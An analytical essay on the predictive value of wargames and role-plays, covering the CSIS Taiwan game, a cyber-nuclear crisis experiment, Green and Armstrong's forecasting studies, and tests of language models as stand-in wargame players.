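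Missile inventories and ranges give a good reason to think it matters whether JASSM-ERs can hit ships. The United States has only about 450 of its dedicated long-range anti-ship missiles, and American teams used them all within the first week of every base game. It has thousands of JASSM-ERs, but if those can't hit ships, American aircraft have to fly closer to the Chinese fleet with shorter-range weapons. Anyone who accepts the inventories and ranges can follow this argument without having played the game.

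The report does not claim to identify causes in the way an experiment would, and it presents the figures from each game as illustrations. It describes two games that differed in how well Taiwan's army fought. The players fired their missiles as fast as they could in one game and saved them in the other. According to the report, this does not show that the quality of Taiwan's army affects how fast anyone fires missiles, because the players had made different choices.

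The same caution applies to the headline that China lost "in most scenarios", because that proportion depends on which scenarios the team chose to play. If it had played Ragnarok ten times, China would have won far more often without any change in the real military balance. Cancian and colleagues also give a conditional conclusion, which is stronger. China is unlikely to succeed if Taiwan resists and the United States joins within days at full strength, can fight from its bases in Japan, and has enough long-range anti-ship missiles.

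### Criticism from two directions

The Institute for China-America Studies in Washington objected that the CSIS game and a similar one by another think tank assume the United States and Japan will automatically intervene. It also found their methods more entertaining than accurate.

The complaint about Japan is mostly wrong. In the base scenario, Japan fights only if China attacks Japan or the American bases there, and one variant keeps Japan neutral. Other variants delay American combat for two weeks or leave Taiwan to fight alone. But the United States fights in every game except one. Cancian and colleagues reply that they set political decisions beforehand so that they could vary them. They say the game shows what might follow from a decision to intervene, not whether a president would make it.

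A challenge from the opposite direction comes from the Pentagon, whose classified games reportedly go much worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues offer what they call informed guesses about why:

- Umpires in classified games often decide results by personal judgement.
- Some games cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest.
- Others are deliberately harsh, to find weaknesses in a plan.
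- Analysts may credit an adversary with everything its equipment could do on paper, as they did with Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when official casualty forecasts were far too high.

The CSIS team responds to the claim that only secret data can produce accurate results by noting that secret data has been badly wrong too. Classified tests gave one American air-to-air missile a 92% hit rate, but in Vietnam it hit 13% of the time. These are reasonable points, but outsiders can't check whether they explain the difference, because only the CSIS team has published its rules.

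The games also stop early. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that they show the United States could deny China its objectives over the first four weeks, with extreme losses, but warns that a longer war might be unpredictable. It also argues that they show China is close to being able to hold ground on Taiwan. Many of the pessimistic games ended in stalemate, and Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that such a war could continue for months. CSIS's later *Lights Out?* repeats the approach with 26 games about a Chinese blockade.

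### The same crisis for 115 teams

Cancian and colleagues distinguish their project from *experimental wargaming*, the method Goldblum and Reddie described, which tests causal claims by randomly assigning players to different versions of a game. For example, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran games in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, to see whether losing a drone is less likely to escalate a crisis. Cancian and colleagues recommend a 2022 article on the method by Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider.

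Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used the method on a much larger scale. Their International Crisis Wargame concerns two equally strong nuclear powers, Our State and Other State. In the milder of its two crises, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State and claims the territory. In the severe one, it invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces.

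The organisers put players into teams of four to six at random, and each team acted as Our State's cabinet. They then assigned each team at random to one of four conditions, which depended on two cards:

- One card stated whether Our State had an *exploit*, a way to hack into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it launching.
- The other stated whether Our State had a *vulnerability*, meaning that Other State could do the same to it.

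A team could have both, either or neither. Each team discussed the crisis, ticked actions on a list of 16, and wrote down its plan. Nobody played Other State or ruled on what the plan achieved, so no opponent or adjudicator could make one team's game differ from another's. This also means the game can't show how a crisis develops after the first response.

Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played the cyber-nuclear crisis game, either online or at sites including the Naval War College, MIT, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Schneider and colleagues report 115 teams, though the teams in their list of sites add up to 117. If the groups that played only the milder crisis took half the usual three hours, the series took about 1,600 player-hours. RAND's nine AI scenarios had taken nearly as many by October 2025.

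| Cards the team received | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Nuclear attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| Exploit only | 41% of 27 | 21% of 24 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% of 30 | 0 of 23 |
| Neither | 28% of 28 | 0 of 24 |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the milder crisis. In the severe one, the percentages imply about eight attacks, all by teams that had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, all eight would come from those teams by chance only about once in 270 tries, so there is strong evidence that the exploit raised nuclear use in this game. But the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be luck, because it amounts to about five teams against three.

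The result on alerts in the milder crisis is also weaker than it looks. About 22 of 57 teams with the exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 16 of 58 without it, a difference of 11 percentage points. Even with 115 teams, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five if the exploit had no effect.

Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be dangerous, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them first. It did lead some teams to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to automate retaliation, which raises the risk of an accidental launch.

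The players also trusted the exploit more than its card justified. Teams tended to rely on their exploit and play down their vulnerability, although both cards used nearly the same cautious wording. In the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit planned to attack Other State's nuclear command system anyway. Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence. The response form may have contributed, because it gave every team a tick-box for that attack, but some teams also built their written plans around it.

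### What one team would have shown

In the severe crisis, 79% of teams that had only the exploit did not use nuclear weapons. A researcher who ran the game once, with one such team, would probably have reported that this kind of cyber weapon does not weaken nuclear restraint. If the team had been among the other 21%, the researcher might have described how a cyber advantage led a cabinet to nuclear war. Either report would be accurate about the session but misleading about the pattern, which appears only in a comparison of many teams with the exploit and many without it.

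Adding one comparison team with neither card would hardly have helped. Such teams never launched a nuclear attack, so if the researcher had paired one with a team that had only the exploit, there was a 79% chance that neither would have launched one and the exploit would have seemed harmless. The researcher would have needed 13 teams with only the exploit to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one nuclear attack.

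When teams were more evenly divided, a single team's choice is close to a coin toss. In the milder crisis, 45% of the teams with only the exploit used it. If the true alert rates are the 39% and 28% observed for teams with and without an exploit, one team of each kind would make the same choice 55% of the time, differ in the direction of the overall result 28% of the time, and differ in the opposite direction 17% of the time.

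The written plans varied as much as the ticks. These three teams all had only the exploit:

- One planned to hack the nuclear command system, give Other State three hours to withdraw, and threaten a nuclear attack.
- Another wanted to destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and force it to surrender.
- A more careful team would have put its forces on alert and used the exploit as pressure, while ruling out launching first.

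Each of these plans gives a vivid and plausible account of how cyber weapons affect a crisis, but an analyst who read only one would have drawn a different policy lesson depending on which.

In the milder crisis, all 115 teams refrained from a nuclear attack, so a single run with any one of them would have given the right answer. If the teams were independent, the chance that another team would attack is below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. A researcher who had run only one team could not have known that the others would behave the same way.

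### Experts, students and foreigners

About 71% of the players were American, 73% were men, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16% were nuclear experts and 15% were cyber experts. The mix varied by location. Most players in Norway and Argentina were naval officers, those in Bangkok were Indian and Pakistani experts, and the MIT and Tufts sessions included graduate students.

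Random assignment made experts as likely as students to receive an exploit, so this mixture largely does not distort the comparison between cards. But random assignment does not show whether experts and students respond differently. Schneider and colleagues report that nuclear and cyber experts, students and ordinary citizens all used the exploit, so expertise did not prevent its use. They leave the effect of expertise and culture on the outcomes to future research.

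That research would need many more teams. Suppose 30% of expert teams and 45% of student teams put their forces on alert. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 160 teams of each kind, or 320 in all, nearly three times as many as played in the whole series. The eight nuclear attacks are far too few to break down by profession or nationality. The work is easier because Schneider and colleagues have published their data, and the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* offers the game materials to anyone who wants to host a session. Schneider has also worked on crisis games in which language models replace the human players.

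Players' nationality may have affected how they saw the crisis. American players in particular fixed on a port in the disputed region that only the briefing booklet mentioned. Schneider and colleagues report that these players struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic asset. This is an observation rather than a measured effect, but it would matter in an exercise about Taiwan, where Americans often have to play a government that cares about territory for other reasons.

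### Deciding alone or in a group

Whether people decide alone or together probably matters as well. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". Another wanted to follow the cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and that player's team also refused. If either had been playing the head of state alone, another game would have included a nuclear war.

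A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If 20% of people would choose a nuclear attack, and cabinets of five people drawn at random decide by majority vote, only about 6% of cabinets would attack. Voting also strengthens majorities, so if 60% of people favoured an attack, about 68% of cabinets would launch one. In real cabinets, members also persuade one another, and a forceful chair can override them. Still, many AI exercises give a whole government or an AI system to one player, so the outcomes may reflect individual opinions that a cabinet would have voted down.

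Researchers have compared games with surveys, which people usually answer alone. In an online session of the International Crisis Wargame, 97.5% of players correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who received the same scenario as a survey. Some of the apparent difference in judgement between players and survey respondents may therefore come from differences in attention.

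SIGNAL, the online game that Goldblum and Reddie used to study low-yield nuclear weapons, provides a more direct comparison. In *Experiences with SIGNAL* (2021), Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju of Sandia National Laboratories describe building it for players in different places. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares results from SIGNAL with those from a survey experiment based on similar situations. Tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited use, made escalation more likely in the survey, but this trend was weaker in the game.

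So the method changed the apparent size of the effect. The comparison does not show why, because SIGNAL players live with their earlier decisions and face opponents who respond, while survey respondents do neither. To isolate the effect of deciding in a group, researchers would have to randomly assign people to play the same game alone or in teams.

AI exercises have seldom used random assignment. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments, funders and think tanks to invest in experimental wargaming for evidence about how people behave. It cites an Institute for Security and Technology exercise on AI in nuclear command systems as a useful recent example, but notes that the exercise was not specifically experimental. Schneider and colleagues' design would suit that subject. Organisers could tell half the cabinets that an AI system had produced the warning of an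 attack and tell the other half that human analysts had, keep everything else the same, and count how many in each half put their forces on alert.

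## Role-plays checked against what happened

Random assignment can show that a card in a briefing changes what players do, but not that a real cabinet would react the same way. Nobody has fought the war in the International Crisis Wargame, so there is no real outcome to compare with the game's results. Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, studied conflicts whose outcomes were known. They gave players a disguised version of a real dispute and counted how often the role-play ended as the dispute had. Their experiments measure predictive validity more directly than any exercise described so far.

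### The same disputes for students, experts and role-players

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, says to treat each session as one observation and to forecast the probability of each decision as the share of sessions that end in it. If four out of five role-plays end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three forecasting methods on six conflicts. For each conflict, everyone received the same description and the same list of three to six possible decisions, including the one actually made. One group, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed the material to 558 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, and 21 of them sent back forecasts. The third group, also mostly students, role-played the conflicts. Each player read one role, then the description,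 and met the other characters to argue the matter out, often for less than an hour. They then recorded the group's decision or, if time had run out, the decision they thought the group would have reached.

Three years later, Green (2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The table shows how often each method predicted the actual decision in the resulting eight conflicts.

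| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% of 14 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% of 10 |
| An appliance maker offers to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% of 12 |
| A telephone company bids for a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% of 10 |
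| Steel managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% of 17 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% of 10 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% of 10 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% of 22 |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play came first in all eight conflicts. If it were really no better than the game theorists, it would beat them in all eight about once in 250 tries. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 academics, students, managers and conflict practitioners what to expect, and their median guesses favored the game theorists, at 50% against 40% for role-play by novices.

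The advantage seems to come from the interaction between the players. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the dispute from the decision-makers' point of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had seen no roles. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) repeated the test on nine conflicts, asking people to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. An expert who reads a scenario and imagines what Beijing would do is using the same method as the naval students.

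### One steel company, seventeen meetings

The steel case is useful for judging how much a single session can tell us. Green took it from a television documentary about an investment decision at British Steel, and called the company Zenith. Ten managers with competing interests had to decide whether to buy zero, one or two new plants. The real board bought two.

Green ran the case with 170 students in 17 groups, and ten groups chose the right answer, two plants. A researcher who had run only one of those sessions would have had a 59% chance of getting it right. Following the majority of several sessions drawn at random from the 17 would have raised the chance to 64% with three sessions, 69% with five, and 78% with nine.

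So repetition helps, but slowly, and it helps because this design leaned towards what actually happened. Seventeen sessions don't firmly establish that lean. The 95% interval for the share of such groups that would buy two plants runs from 33% to 82%, and guessing would achieve 33%.

In the takeover case, only four of the ten sessions ended as the real one did, so a single session was more likely to be wrong than right. The real decision was still the most common outcome, with the other six sessions split among three wrong answers.

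In seven of the eight conflicts, the most common session result matched the real decision. Single sessions were right 62% of the time on average, so combining sessions this way cut the error rate from 38% to 13%. That 13% is one wrong forecast out of eight, and the 95% interval for the success rate of combined forecasts runs from 47% to almost 100%.

The exception was the artists' sit-in. The Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands, but only four of 14 groups did so, and most favoured something milder. More sessions would have made that wrong answer look more certain, because repeating a design does not remove its bias. The bias is visible here because the real outcome is known. Even so, 13 of the 14 groups chose either the real decision or something close to it, so the government would have had fair warning that the artists might do well.

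A forecast can be useful in this way without being right. Armstrong and a fellow editor had to renegotiate their journal's contract with its publisher. Armstrong was confident of a deal, but the talks failed. He ran role-plays of the negotiation only afterwards. Of the 24 role-play forecasts, 42% were of a breakdown, while only 12% of people giving opinions expected one. Most of the role-plays were wrong, but a negotiator who had seen four in ten collapse beforehand would probably have prepared for a breakdown.

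### Were the cases fair?

As Armstrong acknowledges, the main danger is that researchers who look back for test cases tend to pick interesting ones. A conflict is often interesting because its ending surprised the experts, so picking such cases would make expert opinion look bad.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) splits Green's six conflicts into the three easiest and the three hardest. Role-play cut the error of unaided judgement by 48% in the easier group and 50% in the harder one, which he takes as a sign that the choice of cases did not skew the comparison. Green got a similar result in 2005 when he compared role-play with game theorists.

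This check misses part of the problem, because it compares only cases that had already been chosen. The table allows another test. In the three conflicts that Armstrong had used in the 1980s (the artists, the football players and the appliance maker), unaided judges were right 11% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. People score that far below chance when an outcome is surprising. In the five conflicts that Green added, unaided judges averaged 43% and role-play 66%. Role-play's advantage falls from 44 percentage points in the older cases to 23 in the newer ones. That is still large, but 23 points is probably the better estimate of the gain an organiser should hope for. Surprise doesn't fully explain the older results, though, because the football dispute was unresolved when Armstrong chose it.

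Ido Erev and three colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green found three more conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict, such as responses to a new competitor and quarrels over a shared resource. The game theorists got 39% right on these, compared with 26% before. Role-play got 63% right.

The dropped conflict concerned a drug company's board deciding whether to withdraw a medicine that independent scientists had condemned. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts, and role-playing groups in 76%. It was the only one of the six conflicts in which game theorists did better, and without it their average falls from 37% to 28%. The stated reason for leaving it out is that the board met with no opponent in the room. Armstrong had already classed the case that way in 2001, but the decision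 to exclude it was an afterthought. For organisers, the case suggests that where decision-makers simply follow their own interests, a theory of self-interest may forecast their decisions as well as role-playing does.

### Lists, leaks and students

The players chose from a list that always included the actual outcome, which a real forecaster can't count on. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list after the conflict was over. Green replies that people who know a field could usually write a sensible list in advance, but he agrees that unresolved conflicts would be a better test. He also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1. In three conflicts, most of the raters thought no option fully matched what had happened.

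The football comparison depends on whether "strike" means any strike or a long one. Armstrong writes that 60% of the role-plays ended in a strike. Green reports that 60% of the role-plays matched the actual outcome, a long strike, compared with 29% of the game theorists' forecasts. But 88% of the game theorists had forecast a strike of some length. If some of the six role-play strikes were short, the comparison is unfair to the game theorists.

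Players might also have recognised a case. Green and Armstrong changed most of the names, asked participants whether they knew the conflict, and excluded those who identified it. One game theorist recognised the artists' sit-in, so that forecast was excluded. One student recognised the steel case but didn't remember the decision and kept quiet about it. These precautions seem adequate, and any undetected recognition would have helped all three groups anyway.

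People worry more about the use of students, who are unlike the steel executives they play. The evidence is thin but reassuring. In the steel case, eight of the groups had self-declared "natural leaders" as chairman and numerate students in the financial roles. Five of those eight were right, compared with five of the other nine. In the nurses' dispute, two groups consisted of professional negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both named the real settlement as the likely outcome. Two groups are too few to show whether professionals play better.

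In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green (2002) maintains that their concerns don't threaten his conclusion and invites supporters of game theory to repeat the work. An outside replication would help, because nearly all of this evidence comes from two men who expected role-play to do best. Armstrong and his colleagues supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 paper. Armstrong also arranged for the journal to promise acceptance before the reviewers had commented, provided that Green responded reasonably to their concerns. He then published a favourable assessment in the same issue, and he discloses all of this.

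These results may not carry over to AI exercises, because every one of these conflicts was already under way, involved few parties and ended in one decision within months. Armstrong says that role-play works best for conflicts between two sides and less well when many are involved. His example is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students have played out the nomination of a US presidential candidate since 1908. By 1984 they had named the right candidate 13 times out of 18, but over the 12 contests since regular polling began, the students and the polls were each right eight times. An AI exercise with four teams and a ten-year horizon is much less like the steel company case than the convention is.

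### The games that came true

The mock convention has a track record because somebody counted its failures. Most famous predictive games have no such record. Green opens his 2002 paper with one of these games, in which executives at a New Zealand electricity company role-played their competitors in a new market. They did not believe the result, and a manager told Green that the company later suffered for it.

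The best-known example is SIGMA, a series of political-military games that the Pentagon played about Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. According to the record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964), the first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 players, two moves and umpires who settled the results by judgement. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that in these games the American team kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, the bombing kept failing, and the war became long and unpopular. The players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the air force general Curtis LeMay.

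The Hoover Institution (2024), which holds the documents, credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing began and the Marines landed at Da Nang, and a force of up to 500,000 troops, which the United States reached by the end of 1967. Kempster (1985) described a second game from 1964 in the *Los Angeles Times* article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. Armstrong's chapter also cites a Vietnam bombing game as a success for role-play, a few pages before it warns about choosing surprising cases.

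The games seem to have been right, for two different reasons. The American side was realistic because some of the players were the officials who would advise on the real war, and they chose in the game what the government chose a few months later. The bombing failed in the games largely because the umpires ruled that it would. The director of one 1964 game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could deliver from the air or by raids. LeMay complained that the games gave airpower too little weight. The umpires deserve credit for knowing Vietnam better than LeMay did, but role-play had little to do with it, because Green's method predicts what people will decide, not whether bombs will work.

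SIGMA should do little to raise confidence in the next game, because one match among many games is likely even by luck. Suppose a defence ministry plays 40 crisis games over the years, and each has a one-in-ten chance of resembling later events by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 98.5%. If the games had real insight and each had a three-in-ten chance, that figure would be practically 100%, so finding at least one match is almost equally likely either way. A match for a single game named in advance would be much better evidence, since it is three times as likely if the games have real insight.

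People remember SIGMA because the war went much as the games had suggested. If Hanoi had come to terms in 1965, the reports would have looked too pessimistic, and no newspaper would have gone back to them. The series deserves a little more credit than a single game that happened to be right, because several rounds with different players and scenarios agreed. But the same agency ran them, and nobody has published a count of how many of its other games matched events and how many didn't.

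Schneider herself told an audience at Hoover that games shouldn't be judged by how accurately they predict events. In her view, they show what beliefs people bring to a decision. If she is right, SIGMA's accuracy shouldn't count in favour of wargames either.

People are starting to remember AI exercises for their successes too. In 2025, one of the Intelligence Rising facilitators remarked that the game's disruptive changes of president were coming true. But the facilitators had not said beforehand which of their twelve recurring patterns they expected to see, or by when.

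### Putting a date on a storyline

Scoring an AI exercise would require statements, written beforehand, that each give an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. A recurring storyline can be turned into such a statement, though the wording matters a great deal.

The United States and China had difficulty reaching agreement both in Intelligence Rising, where only a few games had an agreement, and in the AI Futures Project's session with a cautious China. The two governments have since held real talks. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails"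 without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

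Here are three ways to make the storyline checkable, each with a deadline of 30 November 2026.

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The two governments will set up no dialogue or channel on AI | Wrong, since September |
| The two leaders will not agree in public on any principle for AI | Disputed: both sides spoke of human control, but in separate accounts |
| The two governments will publish no joint text that limits how either builds or uses AI | Right |

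Someone who wanted to praise the exercises could choose the bottom row, and a critic could choose the top one, because the facilitators never fixed the wording. The three statements were also written after the talks, so they can illustrate the problem but can't be used to score anyone.

A correct forecast is weak evidence that an exercise is useful if the outcome was easy to predict. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Suppose nine sessions in ten ended without a joint text. The exercise would have forecast a 90% chance of no text and, as there was none, scored 0.01. A newspaper reader who thought governments rarely sign such texts quickly and said 97% would have scored 0.0009, so the exercise would have added nothing. For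 the dialogue in the top row, an exercise that gave only a 20% chance would have scored 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by saying 50%.

The comparison with ordinary opinion is therefore as important as the score. Green compared role-play with the forecasts of unaided judges. Organizers of an AI exercise could make a similar comparison with little extra work by asking players to write down their own probabilities before play, then comparing these with the share of sessions that ended in each outcome.

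A harder obstacle is that most AI exercises start from an event that hasn't happened, such as a superhuman coder or a robot insurgency. Their results are conditional on that event, so nobody can score them until it occurs. Organisers who want a score would have to start from the present. The Shenzhen meeting would have suited Green's method well because it had two parties in conflict, a known date and a short list of possible results. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, preferably by a different writer. He also recommends having every player report the outcome separately. If the two descriptions lead to different results, he would write more descriptions and run more sessions with them.

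This needn't take much time. Green estimated that an expert would need a week to write up a conflict. Ten one-hour role-plays with six students each would add the equivalent of only ten expert hours, because he valued a student's hour at a sixth of an expert's. One AI Futures Project session with 12 players uses 48 hours of professionals' time.

However, one summit would provide little evidence about a method's accuracy. Researchers would need more than twenty separate events to tell a method that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. Twenty statements about the same summit would not be a substitute, because they would tend to be right or wrong together.

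No organiser of an AI exercise appears to have published a score of this kind. The Intelligence Rising designers compared their technology tree with real progress, but only afterwards and without measuring how closely the two matched. Kokotajlo did use a measure when he estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, but that is a written scenario, and its writers set the pace rather than players. The closest precedent is still the football dispute. Armstrong's forecast of a strike appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 8 July 1982, while an insurance company was selling policies on the assumption that a strike was much less likely. The players went on strike that season.

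## Language models in place of human players: a US-China crisis and an AI race

Repeating an exercise mainly requires people's time, and a fair comparison of two versions of the AI Futures Project's game would take more than 2,000 hours of it. Language models could play the games needed for that comparison without people having to set aside time.

The main arguments for using language models as players are cost and scale. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officials can rarely spare a day to play, and Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections are even harder to recruit. With model players, designers could run many scenarios for the price of one traditional game and publish their prompts so that others could repeat the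 work. They could also write each player's background instead of relying on whoever was available.

Others doubt that the results would mean much. Worman and Rooney (2025), who work on games at RAND, think AI can help where analysts can check its results against other tools. But they write that using it to impersonate an adversary risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames produce "fundamentally, human data", because players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that may never come out in an interview.

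Part of this dispute is testable, because researchers can give models a game that people have already played and compare the two.

### Sixty crises between two invented countries

Snow Globe is open-source software for playing wargames with language models. IQT (In-Q-Tel), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, built it for open-ended games, in which players say in their own words what they would do. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes three kinds of participant. A player is a model with an optional persona, a written description of the character to play. A team collects its members' answers, and a designated leader merges them into one. The control presents the scenario and writes an account of what results from the players' combined plans. People can fill any of these roles.

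One of Hogan and Brennen's two demonstrations uses HAIWIRE, a tabletop game about AI governance in which a group draws a random incident involving an AI system, then a series of complications, and works out a response to each. Snow Globe finished a game in less than a minute with one model standing in for the whole group, while a small group of people needs 20 minutes or more. They print the beginning of one such game and report no repeated runs.

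They did repeat the other game, in which the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, want the same province. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue a national goal even if that meant starting a war. Each pairing played 20 times, for 60 games in total.

| Leaders | Games with armed conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
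| Dove in Azuristan, hawk in Crimsonia | 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |

The gap between no hawks and one could easily be chance, but the effect of the second hawk is clear. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw percentages, but think the result suggests that repeated runs can show how personalities affect outcomes. However, the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, so the experiment mainly shows that the models roughly followed their instructions. It also included no human games, so even 20 more runs of each pairing would not show how closely the models match human players.

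### Forty-eight expert teams and their simulated counterparts

In *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), an early comparison with people, one committee of people and one committee played by GPT-4 handled the same simulated Taiwan Strait crisis at the same time. Two human committees would probably have disagreed on something too, so a single pair can't show which differences come from GPT-4.

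*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had far more human data to compare with language models. Its 214 human players, mostly with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government, formed 48 teams, each acting as the deputies who advise the US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats harass an American carrier group near Taiwan, and its commander wants to switch on an AI system that can choose targets and fire on its own.

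In the first move, teams could select any of seven orders, from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Whatever they recommended, the AI system then misfired and killed Chinese fishermen. In the second move, teams selected responses ranging from diplomacy to invasion. The two moves offered 21 actions in total. Each team received one of eight versions of the scenario, which varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training with it, and whether China wanted to escalate.

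The researchers then asked three OpenAI models, all now several generations old, to play. A single model simulated all six players on a team. It received the briefing, a description of the players based on the real players' survey answers, and an instruction to behave as people would. For each move, it wrote about 1,050 words of conversation between the six and filled in the team's form. Ten simulated teams played each of the eight versions, for a total of 80 games per set-up the researchers tried.

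| Players | Actions that matched the experts' frequency | Did crew training change the choices? | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | No effect found | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | Yes | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | No effect found | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | No effect found | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, came closest to the experts on the first measure. On the second, it was the only model whose games showed an effect of crew training, which the expert games did not show. GPT-4 came closest on the third. The best stand-in for human players therefore depends on the measure.

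### What a match between frequencies shows

An action "matched" when the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often the experts and the model chose it. A match is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. Suppose half of all expert teams would choose some action and 65% of simulated teams would. With 48 teams on one side and 80 on the other, that 15-point gap would count as a match about six times in ten. Playing fewer games would have produced more matches, because smaller samples make differences harder to detect.

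A mismatch is firmer evidence than a match. If a model behaved exactly like the experts, about one action in 21 would show a significant difference by chance, so the 11 or 12 mismatches of the two newer models reflect real differences.

Matching how often experts choose each action also says little about whole decisions. Suppose half the expert teams combine sanctions with cyberattacks and half use neither, while every simulated team picks just one of the two at random. Each action then has a frequency of 50% in both groups, yet no simulated team has made the same decision as any expert team. Lamparth and colleagues did compare the complete sets of 21 answers, and the models' sets overlapped considerably with the experts' and looked quite unlike random answers. But they reduced the 21 answers to two dimensions for this comparison, and random answers are an easy baseline to beat.

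The count also gives every action equal weight, although firing on Chinese ships could start a war and more domestic intelligence work could not. A model can therefore match most of the list and still differ on the item that matters. GPT-3.5 fired on the ships 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4. The president's orders in the briefing were to protect American lives first, then the ships, and also to avoid escalation. Oddly, adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire, by 17 points.

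The agreement on "no effect" needs the same caution. The expert games had about 24 teams on each side of each comparison, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 40 points or more. If a model also shows no effect, crew training may not have influenced the choices of either the experts or the model, or both samples may have been too small to show a moderate effect.

Averaging the results of several models would not have removed these errors. Compared with the experts, all three models more often ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and all three were more likely to increase domestic weapons production.

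### Colleagues who never argue

The models simulated the meetings poorly. Each of the six players typically spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the models were explicitly told that the players must reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote somewhat better discussions than GPT-3.5.

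This matters for any exercise whose result depends on a group. In the International Crisis Wargame, some players wanted a nuclear attack and their teammates overruled them. If a model writes six players who readily agree with each other, the result reflects a single opinion that no teammate has challenged.

The length of the conversation also changed the models' choices. Without any discussion, they chose less aggressively. Longer conversations brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression but pushed GPT-4o past it, and led all three to select too many actions. The researchers settled on three blocks of dialogue of about 350 words each. Organisers of human exercises also decide how long players talk, but nobody thinks this changes who the players are.

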